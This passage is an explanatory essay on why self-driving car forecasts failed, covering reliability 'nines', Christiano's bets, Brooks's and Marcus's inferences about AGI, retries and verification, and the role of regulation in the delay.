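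His account also explains why demonstrations misled people. In about 2014, a friend at Google's car project gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. If such a ride covered 30 miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/30, or one failure every 10 miles. A flawless ride is therefore good evidence of only about one nine per mile. To show six nines per mile, a fleet would need to drive about 3 million miles without a failure.

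The assumption that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work may even be too optimistic. In the scaling curves that Waymo measured, each further improvement required multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount. If failures fell in inverse proportion to the square root of computation, for example, each nine would take 100 times as much computation as the one before. Developers could keep the effort per nine constant only if better methods, cheaper chips and larger fleets offset this increase.

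Christiano similarly concluded from his lost bets that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than academic benchmarks suggest. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject when he gave ten cities a 60 per cent chance. In hindsight he would have said 30 to 40 per cent, though he thinks 10 per cent would have been just as unreasonable as 60. A single outcome can't show which of these probabilities was best.

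He also disputes that experts were wildly optimistic. Almost everyone he consulted thought even odds were too high, and the three people who worked on driverless cars said his forecast seemed crazy. The executives on Brooks's list are evidence against this, since they ran or funded the projects. But they were also raising money and competing for attention, which Karpathy thinks explains many of the short timelines forecast for AI in general. The engineers' private estimates may have been much better than the public ones.

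### The inference to general AI

Brooks used the slow progress of driverless cars to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in every area, is far off. Such a system could drive, so he reasoned that AGI cannot arrive before AI can drive as people do. In 2019 Urmson said that driverless cars would spread onto roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far away, and probably much further.

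The first step is sound, but the date is not. A reader of the essay quoted another interview from the same spring, in which Urmson said he expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the following 30 to 50. This suggests he was forecasting how long driverless cars would take to replace ordinary ones, not when software would be able to drive. Brooks replied that Urmson meant Level 5. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix the following year, which fits Urmson's forecast of small deployments.

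Under the argument, driving could also be solved at about the same time as AGI. If a general system learned to drive along with everything else, driving would remain unsolved until shortly before AGI, no matter how slowly specialized driving software had improved.

Marcus argued more loosely in 2023 that if driving was still this hard after more than $100 billion of investment and so much data, hopes of AGI soon were "likely wildly unrealistic". Brooks compared the excitement about ChatGPT with that about driverless cars in 2017 and warned that another "AI winter" might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024).

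No such winter has come. In July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* discussed a counterexample, found with an AI model, to a long-standing conjecture in algebra. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models could complete software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Driverless cars were still operating inside geofences when both were published.

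These results are consistent with the strict argument, because AI still lacks a human ability if it cannot drive everywhere a person can. But they are evidence against using driving to predict how soon AI would master other difficult work. Christiano had warned against this in 2023, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. Driving could therefore be at least as hard to automate as engineering or science.

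### Retries and checked answers

Christiano also argued that engineers can test and check their work, while drivers must make a long series of quick decisions without being able to check them. Driving therefore requires far greater reliability. If an AI model solves a mathematical problem in 1 per cent of attempts and a checker can recognize a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average handles 99.99 per cent of miles safely, but it has only about a 30 per cent chance of driving 12,000 miles without such a mistake.

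The 2026 results fit this explanation. Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify. METR's 27-hour figure is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, a success rate far too low for a driverless car.

If the explanation is right, AI should also do worse on office work that is hard to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. But METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so easy checking cannot be the whole explanation.

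Slower vehicles provide another test. A delivery robot travelling on a pavement at walking pace can usually stop when it cannot interpret its surroundings, which allows something like a retry. Commenters on Christiano's post cited company figures showing that the robot maker Starship had completed 100,000 deliveries by August 2019, over a year before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. By April 2023 Starship had made 4 million. The robots may have started earlier because their mistakes do less harm, but they also have remote operators, and pavements are simpler than roads.

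Karpathy accepts that mistakes do more harm in driving than in many other tasks, but he thinks they can be serious in software too. An error in production code can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel added that a coding agent works so fast that it could make a once-in-seven-years mistake much sooner than a human programmer would. On this view, unreliability will also limit the use of AI in software wherever nobody checks the output. Marcus similarly predicted that people would stay involved in medicine for a very long time. His forecast could hold even if AI progresses rapidly in mathematics.

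Other differences between the tasks may also contribute to the gap between driverless cars and language models. A driving model has to react within a fraction of a second on a computer that fits in the car, while a language model can run for hours in a data centre. Each additional driverless taxi also requires another car. The 2026 results do not show how much of the gap comes from these constraints and how much from the lack of retries in driving.

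### Whether law and caution caused the delay

Another reply to Marcus is that the delay is poor evidence about AI's abilities, because cars could have driven themselves earlier if regulators and companies had accepted more risk. Christiano thought in 2023 that the technology and regulation were mature enough for deployment, so the date a tenth city would get a service depended largely on circumstances, and that the pandemic had set ride services back. Permits can delay a service regardless of how capable its software is, as in London and New York.

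The law does not explain why Musk's forecasts were wrong, however. In June 2016 he predicted complete autonomy in less than two years and expected regulators to take at least another year, so he forecast the technology separately from its approval. Tesla could have made the demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York with a person in the driver's seat ready to take over, but it had not done so by the end of 2017. Regulators gave Cruise permission before its technology was ready and withdrew that permission after the crash.

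Karpathy's nines allow a rough estimate of how long caution could have delayed Waymo. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is a factor of 5.6, or about three quarters of a nine. An improvement of that size would take between one and two years at Tesla's pace under Karpathy. If Waymo had expanded as soon as its cars matched human drivers, it might have reached ten cities in 2024 or 2025, still after Christiano's deadline. The estimate applies Tesla's pace to Waymo and leaves out the time Waymo spent gathering evidence that its cars were safe. That time was due partly to caution and partly to the technical problem of measuring how reliable the cars were.
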